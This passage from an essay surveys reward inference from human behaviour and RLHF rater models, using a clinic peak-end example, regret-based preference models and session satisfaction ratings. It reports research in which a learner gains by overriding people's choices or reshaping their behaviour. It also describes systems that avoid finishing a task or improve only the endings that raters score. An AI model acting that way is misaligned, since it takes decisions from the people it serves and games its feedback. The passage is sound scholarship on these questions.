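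The basic proof pairs any reward with a procedure that ignores the reward and always returns the person's actual behaviour. The pair fits that behaviour perfectly, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any plan the learner adopts, there is therefore some reward on which the plan does at least half as badly as the worst possible mistake.

Such a procedure is obviously contrived, and the usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this remedy fails:

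1. Any pair that explains the behaviour is enough to generate it, because one can run the procedure on the reward. So a program for the behaviour need be only slightly longer than a program for the simplest pair.
2. A program for the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become a useless pair. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a procedure that always takes the highest immediate reward.
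3. The useless pair is therefore about as simple as the simplest pair there is.

They also show that reversing both the assumed reward and the way the person pursues it leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Someone who competently seeks a reward behaves just like someone who has the opposite reward and pursues it as badly as possible. Describing the reversed pair takes little more than two extra minus signs, so a preference for simpler explanations can't rule it out.

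The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the right pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue but don't prove that the right pair is more complex than the useless ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. But even if this argument fails, the reversed pair ties with the right one in complexity.

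Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that no sensible learner would consider such explanations, but they would add that the data alone can't rule them out. Ruling them out takes what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly make these assumptions when they judge one another, and often make the same ones.

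### Four explanations of one set of choices

Suppose a clinic's patients have each had two versions of a painful procedure. The shorter one had pain of 2, 5 and 8 in successive minutes, and the longer one added a fourth minute at 4. When the clinic asks which version they would rather repeat, 70 out of 100 choose the longer. With β at 0.42, the logistic choice model predicts this if the longer version has a two-point advantage, and a learner can explain that advantage in several ways.

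Patients may want as little total pain as possible but rely on a peak-end memory. They remember the shorter version as an 8 and the longer one as a 6.

Patients may value a gentle ending for itself. If each point the pain falls from its peak is worth 1.5 points to them, an ending four points below the peak is worth 6. The extra minute subtracts 4, so patients who judge correctly are two points better off with it.

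They may care about the memory itself. If each point of remembered pain counts as a loss of 3 points because they have to live with it, remembering a 6 instead of an 8 is worth 6 points, and they again end up two points ahead.

Or they may want pain, as much of it as possible, and choose backwards, taking whichever version they remember as having less of it.

The next patient has just reached the worst minute, and the doctor can either stop or add a minute at 4. For each explanation, the table shows what a learner would do and what most patients would choose in three further tests. In the last test, the patient remembers her two earlier procedures but knows that a sedative will make her forget the next one.

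| Explanation | Learner's decision for the next patient | Choice with both pain records on display | Choice at the worst moment | Choice if she will forget the next procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants less pain, has peak-end memory | Stop | Shorter | Stop | Longer |
| Values a gentle ending | Add the minute | Longer | Continue | Longer |
| Values a better memory | Add the minute, unless she will forget it | Longer | Continue | Shorter |
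| Wants pain, chooses backwards | Cause as much pain as possible | Shorter | Stop | Longer |

A learner that treats patients as valuing gentle endings would not keep adding minutes indefinitely, because a fifth minute at 4 would add another 4 points of pain without making the ending any gentler.

The sedative test, in which a patient knows she will forget the procedure, distinguishes valuing a gentle ending from valuing a better memory. A patient who cares only about what she will remember has no reason to accept the extra minute. But one who misremembers her earlier procedures still chooses the longer version, because she is relying on those memories.

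No test can distinguish patients who want less pain from patients who want pain and choose backwards. Both groups make the same choices in all three tests, and they would in any test we added, because the backwards procedure is defined to produce the same choices as the ordinary one. The other two explanations also have reversed versions that are equally hard to exclude. To rule out all the reversed versions, the learner must assume that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, but the learner can't derive it from the choices it observes.

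Deciding whether patients have a bias or a taste for good endings requires a more controversial assumption. If patients saw both records and still chose the longer version, they would seem to value a gentle ending, but they might instead be misjudging the written records too, perhaps by averaging when they should add, as many of Liersch and McKenzie's readers seem to have done. Even if they switched to the shorter version, the rows of numbers might have distracted them from something they care about. Similarly, a patient who asks to stop at the worst moment might value a gentle ending but be giving in to the prospect of relief, much as Alice gave in to the doughnut.

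So the tests work only if the learner already assumes how people choose in each situation. If a bias persists however the clinic presents the options, it produces the same behaviour as a taste, so telling them apart requires an assumption. The learner could reasonably assume that people reveal what they value when they choose with both records in front of them, which is close to what the tests for an informed preference require.

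Knowing what happens inside a person's head might help explain their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at poker with a very strong hand, calling a bet from Bob. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is even better. She would call in either case. If she were a program, reading her code could show which explanation was right, provided that its variables meant what their names suggest. For clinic patients, a brain recording that showed them recalling only the worst and last minutes would support the memory explanation, but someone would first have to work out what the signals meant.

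*Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism for such a bias. It shows how artificial learners can come to overvalue peaks because of how they assign credit for an outcome to earlier steps, and presents this as a computational parallel to the peak-end rule. If human memory works similarly, a preference for better peaks and endings could be a by-product of learning. The preference would then be less likely to reflect anything valuable, but a person who knew its origin could still endorse it.

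### Learning the bias from data

A learner can try to discover a person's bias instead of assuming one in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns rewards into actions, then used it to infer rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they tried two sets of assumptions. Both assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations. One also assumes that the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks, while the other assumes that the person is close to optimal.

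Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were naive or sophisticated discounters, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Including an unbiased type and a noisy version of each, there were 12 types. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

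| Learner's approach | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the choice procedure, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the choice procedure, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the choice procedure, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last row is roughly what we would expect from the impossibility result. A network free to learn any procedure explained the behaviour but recovered almost nothing of value. In a separate check, that version was the best at predicting what most of the simulated people would do on new grids, so a model that predicts behaviour well may still infer the wrong rewards.

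Shah and colleagues found that learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but they were still disappointed because their network planned poorly. For an unbiased person, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation averaged only 71.9% over all 12 simulated people, because it assumed optimal behaviour and did very badly with most of the noisy ones.

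None of the simulated biases involved memory, and both sets of assumptions would cause problems when endings shape people's choices. Assuming that people are close to optimal is meant to help the learner find biases, but it makes the learner favour explanations in which people make few mistakes. At the clinic, the learner would treat the bias as a preference, concluding that patients value gentle endings or better memories, because patients who value either are choosing well.

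The alternative is to tell the learner what patients value in some procedures so that it can work out how they err. But the result then depends on how the engineers calculate the rewards. If they sum the pain, the learner will infer a peak-end bias, and if they give credit for gentle endings, it will infer that patients choose sensibly.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also concludes that methods based on behaviour alone inevitably depend on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. It describes earlier work that used known rewards as well as behaviour, including a system that estimated drivers' skill from the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable. The value of a gentle ending can't be used as a known reward in this way because it is still in question.

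### When the assumed bias is wrong

Many systems still don't model systematic bias. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from behaviour, and find that both fields start by assuming that people maximise expected reward. This assumption can work well, as in the largest application they know of, which inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

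When a learner's model of behaviour is wrong, its output may not reveal the error. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the learner still arrives at a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as noisily rational could be worse than making no inference and keeping the learner's initial guess.

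How much a small error matters depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed cases in which a tiny mistake about human behaviour led to an enormous mistake about rewards. They also proved a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

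Here c is a positive number that measures how sharply the probabilities of a person's choices curve as the rewards change. If c isn't too small, improving the model steadily lowers the limit on the error in the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases behaved well in their experiments. But no positive c would work for someone who chose strictly by peak and end, because the reward of a wet day in the middle of the week could change without affecting her choice. The guarantee would therefore not apply to her.

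*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for people who are slightly mistaken about their own objective. It shows that the inferred rewards carry over to new settings about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This guarantee is useful for a system that only has to match people, but not for one that is supposed to correct their mistakes, because the system learns those mistakes too.

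Most of this research also assumes that people's behaviour is fixed over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes this assumption in earlier methods for modelling human errors, and instead tries to infer rewards from someone who is still learning. That is more realistic for patients, whose memories change with every procedure, but an AI system could easily mistake a lasting memory bias for inexperience that will fade.

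More active methods can distinguish some biases. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, while an observer sees only her choices. Suppose she fails to notice a fifth of her successes. If her options succeed 50% and 80% of the time, she will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 40% and 64% of the time, given the same starting beliefs and the same way of exploring. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer cannot tell the two users apart, however many choices it sees. In their simulations, every method they tried did no better than chance.

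The observer can do better against confirmation bias, in which users discount failures of an option they already believe in. If the observer makes the option fail repeatedly, unbiased users abandon it while biased users keep choosing it. In simulations, the two groups became easy to distinguish after 16 forced rounds, or 27 if users remained free to choose. Biechy and colleagues warn that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that real systems should never fabricate outcomes. The test also does not help with some fixed biases, including that of the user who misses a fifth of her successes.

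For ending preferences, the corresponding intervention is to change only an episode's ending, as the colonoscopy trial did. This can show that endings influence what people choose. But people who value good endings would respond the same way as people whose memories mislead them, so the learner can't use the intervention to distinguish the two groups.

A learner that wrongly infers a bias may interfere with people's choices as well as give bad advice. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if people fall short of maximising the reward a learner attributes to them, the learner can score higher by overriding their decisions or changing how they behave. At the clinic, a learner that assumes patients want only to minimise total pain would score highest by taking the choice of procedure away from the 70 who prefer the longer one.

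## Comparing clips of behaviour: what raters are assumed to add up

The clinic's patients chose between procedures they had been through themselves, but robots and chatbots usually learn from raters who compare clips or other samples of a system's behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* made this method popular in 2017, and its test tasks included a backflip.

Raters watch a clip from start to finish and answer afterwards. If they give extra weight to how it ended, the learner has to interpret that, just as it does with patients who misremember their own pain, even though raters feel nothing of what happens in the clip.

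Most systems that learn from comparisons of clips use a choice model based on summed reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Researchers usually measure how well the model fits by its cross-entropy loss. For each comparison, they take minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer, then average over all comparisons. A model that always gives 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives the rater's answer 100% scores 0.

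### Watching a clip is also an experience

Bewley and Lecue use the summing assumption, but explain in an appendix why they doubt it. When clips are videos, the peak-end rule suggests that raters will give extra weight to the most intense parts and to the later ones, which they remember better. The order of the clips can matter too, because a rater who sees one after the other may judge the second against the first.

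In their own experiments with people, Bewley and Lecue therefore placed the two videos side by side and looped them with no time limit, so raters could review every part as often as they liked. Bewley and Lecue call this a partial remedy, which seems right. Looping should reduce forgetting, and it makes the ending less distinct because the last frame leads straight back to the first. But an intense moment may stand out just as much after repeated viewings. Looping also wouldn't stop raters from averaging, as many of Liersch and McKenzie's readers seem to have done.

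Bewley and Lecue see a more fundamental problem in that raters may judge a clip by what they expect to happen next, or by what nearly happened, neither of which is in the clip. They conclude that the case for summing rests on simplicity and mathematical convenience, not on psychological evidence.

### The value of where a clip stops

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* turns expectations about what happens next into a choice model. It assumes that raters respond to a clip's regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. If chance plays no part, the formula is:

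regret = V(start) − (S + V(end))

S is still the clip's summed reward. V(start) is the highest total reward achievable from the point where the clip starts, and V(end) is the highest achievable from where it stops. Regret is therefore how much of the achievable total was lost through the behaviour in the clip. The probability that a rater prefers clip 1 follows the same logistic curve as before, with β set to 1 and regret₂ − regret₁ replacing S₁ − S₂.

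Suppose a vehicle loses one point for every step it takes, and its goal is five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps in the opposite direction.

| Clip | Sum | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The sums are equal, so a summing model predicts that raters will split evenly. The regret model gives a 98% chance that a rater prefers the first clip, which is surely closer to what people would do.

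The sum can favour the wrong clip. In another of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. The other shows a car that was about to crash escaping with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet. A rater with perfect memory and no taste for good endings would still prefer the second, because a clip is an excerpt and its last state determines what can follow.

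The researchers tested the two models with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. People recruited online learned these values by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons by 50 people.

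Regret predicted these answers better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for the sum. The difference is modest, since the regret model typically gave the rater's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the summing model about 54%. But endpoints also mattered separately from the sum. When the researchers held the difference between two clips' sums constant, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the vehicle's prospects, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

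The regret model also led to better driving when there were few comparisons to learn from. With enough data, both models produced near-optimal routes, but the summing model did so only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than a vehicle moving at random.

### Foresight as a third explanation

When people give extra weight to endings, they may be correctly anticipating what the last state leads to, rather than expressing a value or making a memory error. A learner that treated this foresight as a bias and corrected for it would prefer the clip that ends with the car about to hit the wall.

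Under this formula, foresight can't be the explanation when two clips start in the same place and both run until the task is over. Nothing is then left to collect, so V(end) is zero and the regret model makes the same predictions as the sum. The cold-water trials and the two holidays were complete in this sense. Their endings could still affect what happened later, but only through memory.

A designer could use this difference to find out why raters favour better endings, by showing them some clips that stop midway and some complete episodes:

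| Why the rater favours the better ending | Clip that stops midway | Complete episode |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees what will follow | Extra weight on the last state | No extra weight |
| Values episodes that end well | Extra weight only if the last state suggests how the episode will end | Extra weight |
| Remembers the end best | Extra weight | Extra weight |

In practice, the results would be less clear-cut, because one rater can have all three motives. Looping the clips, as Bewley and Lecue did, would help separate the last two, since a memory error should shrink when raters can rewatch them.

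Foresight is harder to define when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has ended up in a good position after a bad decision. A rater could judge the clip by either one, and the general version of the regret model assumes they judge the decision. It compares each action's average result, over everything that might happen, with that of the best action available at the time, so a lucky ending doesn't count in the clip's favour.

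Raters can also misjudge what will follow. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, point out that the value of an end state depends on who continues from it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's judgments.) A car on a short road along a cliff is well placed with a perfect driver but in danger with a clumsy one. In their simplest example, a safe move scores nothing, while a risky one leads to a junction where the system gains or loses 10 points depending on its next choice. The risky move is better only if the system will choose correctly more than half the time.

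Dandekar and colleagues therefore propose that raters judge clips by what they believe the system can do. In an experiment with people, they changed those beliefs with simple prompts, and this significantly changed which clips people preferred. They also prove a limit on the damage from a mistaken belief, for a simplified case in which raters compare single steps without random error. If a rater's estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate that would train the system best, then

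loss in expected total reward ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ makes each step count γ times as much as the one before. When γ is 0.95, the loss can be up to 20 times the mistake.

### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if raters respond to regret but the learner assumes they respond to sums of reward, it learns an approximation of each action's optimal advantage instead of its reward. Optimal advantage measures how an action compares with the best one available at that point. It is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one.

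If the estimates are exact, a system that treats them as rewards and plans ahead will behave optimally. The planning is unnecessary, because the system could pick the action with the highest estimate at each step. Knox and colleagues suggest that the optimal behaviour explains why the summing assumption has worked so well in practice, even though it describes raters poorly.

Errors in the estimated rewards can also affect whether the system ever finishes a task. If all clips are the same length, adding a constant to the estimated reward for every step changes none of the predicted answers, so the comparisons can't show what that constant should be. But if the constant lets the system collect a positive total by repeating a loop, it will avoid finishing, and if it makes every loop's total negative, the system will always finish, even when people would rather it carried on. Knox and colleagues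 reduce this problem by letting clips continue past the end of a task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, but they warn that some arbitrary bias often remains. In the cold-water experiment, a bias against finishing would keep the person's hand in the water.

Mistaking advantage for reward creates a further problem if the learner is supposed to look after someone's welfare, because advantage measures how good a person's decisions are, not how well the person fares. A patient who has a terrible week but always makes the best available decision gets a total of 0, while someone who has a lovely week but makes one poor decision gets less than 0. A learner that treated these totals as well-being would wrongly rank the terrible week above the lovely one, though it might still give each person good advice.

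The question of how raters combine moments mostly doesn't arise for chatbots, because raters usually compare single answers. But developers train the chatbot as if nothing came after each answer, which is odd for a system that holds long conversations. Knox and colleagues observe that the regret model would justify this training, because raters would already have considered where an answer was likely to lead.

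### Rewards that depend on history

None of these models can represent someone who values a good ending for its own sake, because they all give each moment a reward that doesn't depend on what came before. For example, the clinic patients value an easing of pain, and we again assume that each point by which the pain has fallen from its peak by the end is worth 1.5 points to them. The table applies this assumption to four two-minute procedures.

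| Pain in each minute | Total pain | Bonus for easing | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| 4, 8 | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| 8, 4 | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| 8, 8 | 16 | 0 | −16 |

Suppose a learner gives each minute a reward based on how much it hurts and whether it comes first or second. The pair of procedures 4-4 and 8-8 has one 4 and one 8 in the first minute and one 4 and one 8 in the second, and so does the pair 4-8 and 8-4. The two pairs must therefore have the same total reward. But their total values are −24 and −18, so no rewards of this kind can fit those values.

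The learner can solve this by remembering one more number, the worst pain so far. At the end, it adds 1.5 points for each point by which the current pain is below that number. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give a general form of this solution:

total = R(s₁, a₁, h₁) + R(s₂, a₂, h₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T, h_T)

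At each step, s is the state, a is the action and h is a hidden state that summarises what matters about the past. The learner updates h at every step and still adds up the rewards. It has to learn both the rewards and what h should keep from the past.

Early and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. In one, a treasure is worth something only if the system has already collected a key, but the learner is given only the system's position. A learner that gave each position a fixed reward predicted the totals badly, with a mean squared error of 7.8. Neural networks with a memory reduced the error to between 0.4 and 0.5.

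These results required a lot of data. For each task, a computer program labelled several thousand trajectories with their exact totals. People find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to give an exact total, but a comparison contains much less information. The labels didn't have to be perfect, however. On almost every measure, Early and colleagues had to shuffle at least 30% of them before their best network did as badly as the memoryless learner did with perfect labels.

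Planning also becomes harder, because the system needs to know the hidden state to choose well, and in the tests, systems without access to it performed poorly. With pain on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, a planner that ignores the past has 11 levels to consider, while one that tracks the worst pain so far has 66 combinations of current and worst pain, which is still easily manageable. Velleman's view would require the system to recognise that an election victory rewards years of struggle, which would take a far more elaborate memory.

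*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) represents the past with a finite-state machine, so the learner is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to find the right machine. *Preference Transformer* (2023) uses a neural network that gives each step a history-dependent reward and a weight, and fits the weighted sum to real people's comparisons. The peak-end score is a weighted sum of this kind in which only the peak and the end have any weight.

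Borrowing from the peak-end rule doesn't always improve predictions. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* tests two assumptions on 876 occasions when people stepped in to correct a robot arm. One is that the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to a peak and then worsen until the person intervenes. The other is that it seems only to worsen. The second assumption predicted the time of the intervention more accurately, with an average error of 0.94 seconds instead of 1.11. This is little evidence about memory, though, because people were reacting to the robot as it moved rather than judging it afterwards.

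A reward that depends on history can represent an error in the rater's memory as easily as something the rater values. Early and colleagues list the peak-end rule among the biases that a hidden state could capture, and note that the maths is the same whether the hidden state is in the world or in the rater's mind. In a footnote, they ask whether a system that has learned such a bias should honour it or correct for it. They leave that question to people with more relevant expertise, but say the model needs to include the bias either way.

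### Changing the raters instead

Engineers can also keep a simple model and try to make raters behave more like it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using the delivery game from the regret experiment. They tried to move some people towards summing and others towards regret, and compared both groups with a control group.

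In the first experiment, people saw each clip's sum of rewards or its regret while they compared 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told them to use these numbers. This is only a proof of concept, because in practice engineers wouldn't know the true rewards and couldn't calculate either number.

In the second experiment, people learned to calculate the numbers themselves. The regret group learned to work out a clip's "biggest possible final score", which is its score plus the best score still available from where it stopped. This ranks two clips the same way as regret does if they start in the same place. People practised the calculation with feedback, then compared 50 pairs of clips.

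In a follow-up, people were taught in the delivery game but then compared clips from a spaceship game that had different rewards. The last kind of intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the summing group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

In the table, "clear" means that the result would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01).

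| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summing | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Change the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Could be chance |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. The people who calculated it reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. Their answers also had less room to move towards the regret model, because the control group's answers were already close to it. The regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the summing model fitted the answers of people who had learned to sum.

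The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this would lead people to judge a clip by its rewards and where the vehicle ended up, including any luck. Any such effect was too small to distinguish from chance, but people's answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

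Most of the interventions also helped the learner infer better rewards, judged by how often the resulting vehicle drove near-optimally. The main exception was teaching people to sum in the delivery game. Their answers fitted the summing model better, but the vehicle trained on them did worse than one trained on the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the summing model, which can fail to identify the right rewards even when raters follow it.

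### Correcting an error or overwriting a preference

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. That is reasonable for the delivery game, where the rules set the rewards and the aim was the highest total score, so nobody had to give up a preference of their own to add up the rewards correctly.

There are no such rules for a medical procedure or a holiday. If the clinic teaches patients to add up their pain and then asks them to compare 2-5-8 with 2-5-8-4, they will choose the shorter version. This corrects an error if a patient wants as little pain as possible and was relying on a misleading memory, but it replaces her standard with the clinic's if she values a gentle ending. When clips stop midway, teaching raters to add up what they see may also teach them to ignore what they can see coming, as with the car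 and the wall.

The lesson also removes evidence that would have helped to separate patients' values from their errors. Before it, patients might have answered differently when they saw the full record of both procedures. Afterwards, every patient who follows the method gives the same answer. The summing model then fits almost perfectly, but only because the clinic taught patients to answer as the model predicts.

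How much this matters depends on what the patients valued to begin with. In the earlier clinic example, adding the minute costs 4 points to a patient who only wants less pain, while leaving it out costs 2 points to one who values a gentle ending. If p is the probability that a given patient values the ending, leaving the minute out has the lower expected cost when

2p < 4(1 − p)

This holds whenever p is below two-thirds. The cold-water evidence suggests that p is low for short pains, so a clinic that had to use one rule for everyone would do better to leave the minute out. But the threshold depends on invented values, and p could be much higher for holidays or careers.

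Informed-preference theory would treat the interventions differently. Giving a patient the totals and the minute-by-minute record provides relevant facts and lets her decide how to use them, whereas telling her to choose the lower total also tells her what to value. The first experiment comes closer to informing people, because it showed them numbers without instructions. But it showed only one number per clip, and people tend to use whatever information they are given. A fairer display would include the sum, the peak and the ending.

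Simple desire-satisfaction theory provides less reason for the training. If a patient learns to report sums but still wants a gentle ending, her answers become worse evidence of what she wants. If the training changes what she wants, the clinic can satisfy her new desire but can't use it to justify the training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of comparisons under different instructions, because each can reveal something the other misses. In the lottery example, raters comparing outcomes would judge winning better than losing, while raters comparing decisions would judge buying the ticket a mistake. For endings, a designer could similarly ask some raters to judge each episode's total and others to choose which episode they would rather have. If the answers differed, the designer would at least know there was a disagreement to investigate.

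### A learner that favours peaks by itself

A system can also come to favour peaks when its raters don't. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) shows this with a choice between two paths of ten steps. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peaked path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81.

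The learner estimated these values from experience. It used an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent steps that lets a surprising reward change the estimates for the steps that led to it. A number from 0 to 1, called λ, sets how slowly the record fades. The learner wrongly rated the peaked path higher when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5, but ranked the paths correctly outside that range.

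According to the paper, one large reward causes a large adjustment to the network. Because the network uses the same weights to estimate every step, this adjustment can outweigh many small ones from the steady path. The reversal disappeared when the researchers switched to RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each adjustment by the typical size of recent ones.

The reversal may have a simpler explanation. The experiment multiplies the error at each successive step by a further factor of λ. With λ at 0.3, an error at the tenth step counts about 50,000 times less than one at the first. A learner that adjusts in fixed proportion to the weighted error would then learn about late rewards very slowly, and could learn about the 10 at the third step long before it learned about most of the 2s on the steady path. An adaptive optimiser would compensate by enlarging the small adjustments. If this explanation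 is right, the bias is towards early rewards rather than peaks, and moving the 10 to the ninth step should remove the reversal.

The paper goes further and presents the peak-end rule as emerging in any system that assigns credit in similar ways. That is a lot to conclude from one environment with two paths and a network with 16 hidden units. The experiment also didn't vary the final reward, so it gives no separate evidence about endings. And the learner moved at random while estimating the value of each path, so its mistaken estimates never affected its choices.

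Even so, the result gives engineers a reason to check the learner before drawing conclusions about people. If a travel planner kept booking one excellent day and neglecting the rest of the week, its users might prefer peaks, or its raters might have given peaks too much weight in memory. The planner might also have learned the right rewards but miscalculated which week had more of them. Retraining it on the same rewards with a different optimiser would be an easy way to test this last possibility.

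## Ratings given at the end of a session and the incentive to improve only the ending

Unlike people who watch and compare clips, users of a search engine, recommendation service or chatbot go through the session themselves, and they often give it a single score at the end. A developer with these scores is in much the same position as a hospital with colonoscopy ratings, but can also retrain the system on the scores repeatedly. If the scores depend heavily on how sessions end, training will improve the endings first and may not improve much else.

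### What session ratings follow

Web search offers some of the best evidence, because researchers can score the results of each query separately. Jiang and Allan (2016), in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session*, analysed 80 sessions in which 20 people each worked on four search tasks for about ten minutes per task. They scored each query by how near the top the search engine had ranked the relevant pages, and compared those scores with how well people said afterwards they had done and how hard they said the task was.

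| Quality of the session's queries | Correlation with self-rated performance | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −.02 | .09 |
| Average | .35 | −.33 |
| Best query | .27 | −.19 |
| Worst query | .35 | −.36 |
| First query | .26 | −.18 |
| Last query | .37 | −.44 |

Eighty sessions are too few to distinguish a correlation of .35 from one of .37, so people may have averaged over all their queries or relied on the worst and last ones. They don't seem to have added them up, because the sum depends mostly on the number of queries, and people who needed more queries tended to think they had done worse.

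This differs from the cold-water subjects' mistake. Another half-minute of pain adds to the total, but a ninth query often means the first eight didn't work. Someone who wants a train time gains nothing from finding it twice. For search, and for many other tasks people give assistants, a learner that sums rewards has to subtract a penalty for each extra turn, or it will count a long struggle as a success.

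Some standard measures of search sessions give later queries less weight. In the version that Jiang and Allan tested, the fifth query counts two-thirds as much as the first, but removing this discount barely changed the correlations. However, a later laboratory study of complex search tasks, *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2019), found that satisfaction with a session correlated mostly with its last query. *Cascade or Recency* (2020) proposes measures that account for this effect and reports that it varies greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task.

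Memory is only one possible explanation for the extra weight people give the last query when they rate a search session. A search often ends because the person has found the answer or given up, so the last query shows whether the session succeeded, and it makes sense to weight it more. To separate the effect of success from that of memory, researchers would need sessions in which people found the answer midway and then ran a few idle searches.

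There is less evidence about conversations. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) cites psychological research that predicts extra weight for the beginning and the end, with the end mattering more when people judge immediately. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that users don't weigh every turn equally. An earlier study, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), collected 1,042 end-of-session ratings of a voice assistant from ten people. Its model predicted the ratings from features of the last turn and an average over all turns, so it allows for extra weight on the ending but doesn't establish it.

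*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides better data on how bad moments relate to overall ratings. In the study, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with chatbots, averaging ten turns. After each conversation, they rated every reply for empathy on a five-point scale and then rated the chatbot's empathy overall. Conversations with at least one poor reply got overall ratings about 0.66 points lower, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic and the person's characteristics.

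That is more than averaging would predict from one bad reply. People considered empathy relevant to slightly under half the replies, so a typical conversation had four or five such replies. Changing one of those from good (4) to poor (2) lowers the average by only about 0.4. But some conversations had several poor replies, and an annoyed user may have marked down both individual replies and the whole conversation. Suh and colleagues also didn't test whether a poor reply lowered the overall rating more when it came at the end.

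*Which Moments Matter?* (2026) similarly found that the worst moment and the end of a bus or train trip best predicted passengers' satisfaction, though the paper cites other work in which an average weighted by duration did better. When people expect a service to work, the peak that matters may usually be the worst moment.

### Two conversations about a phone bill

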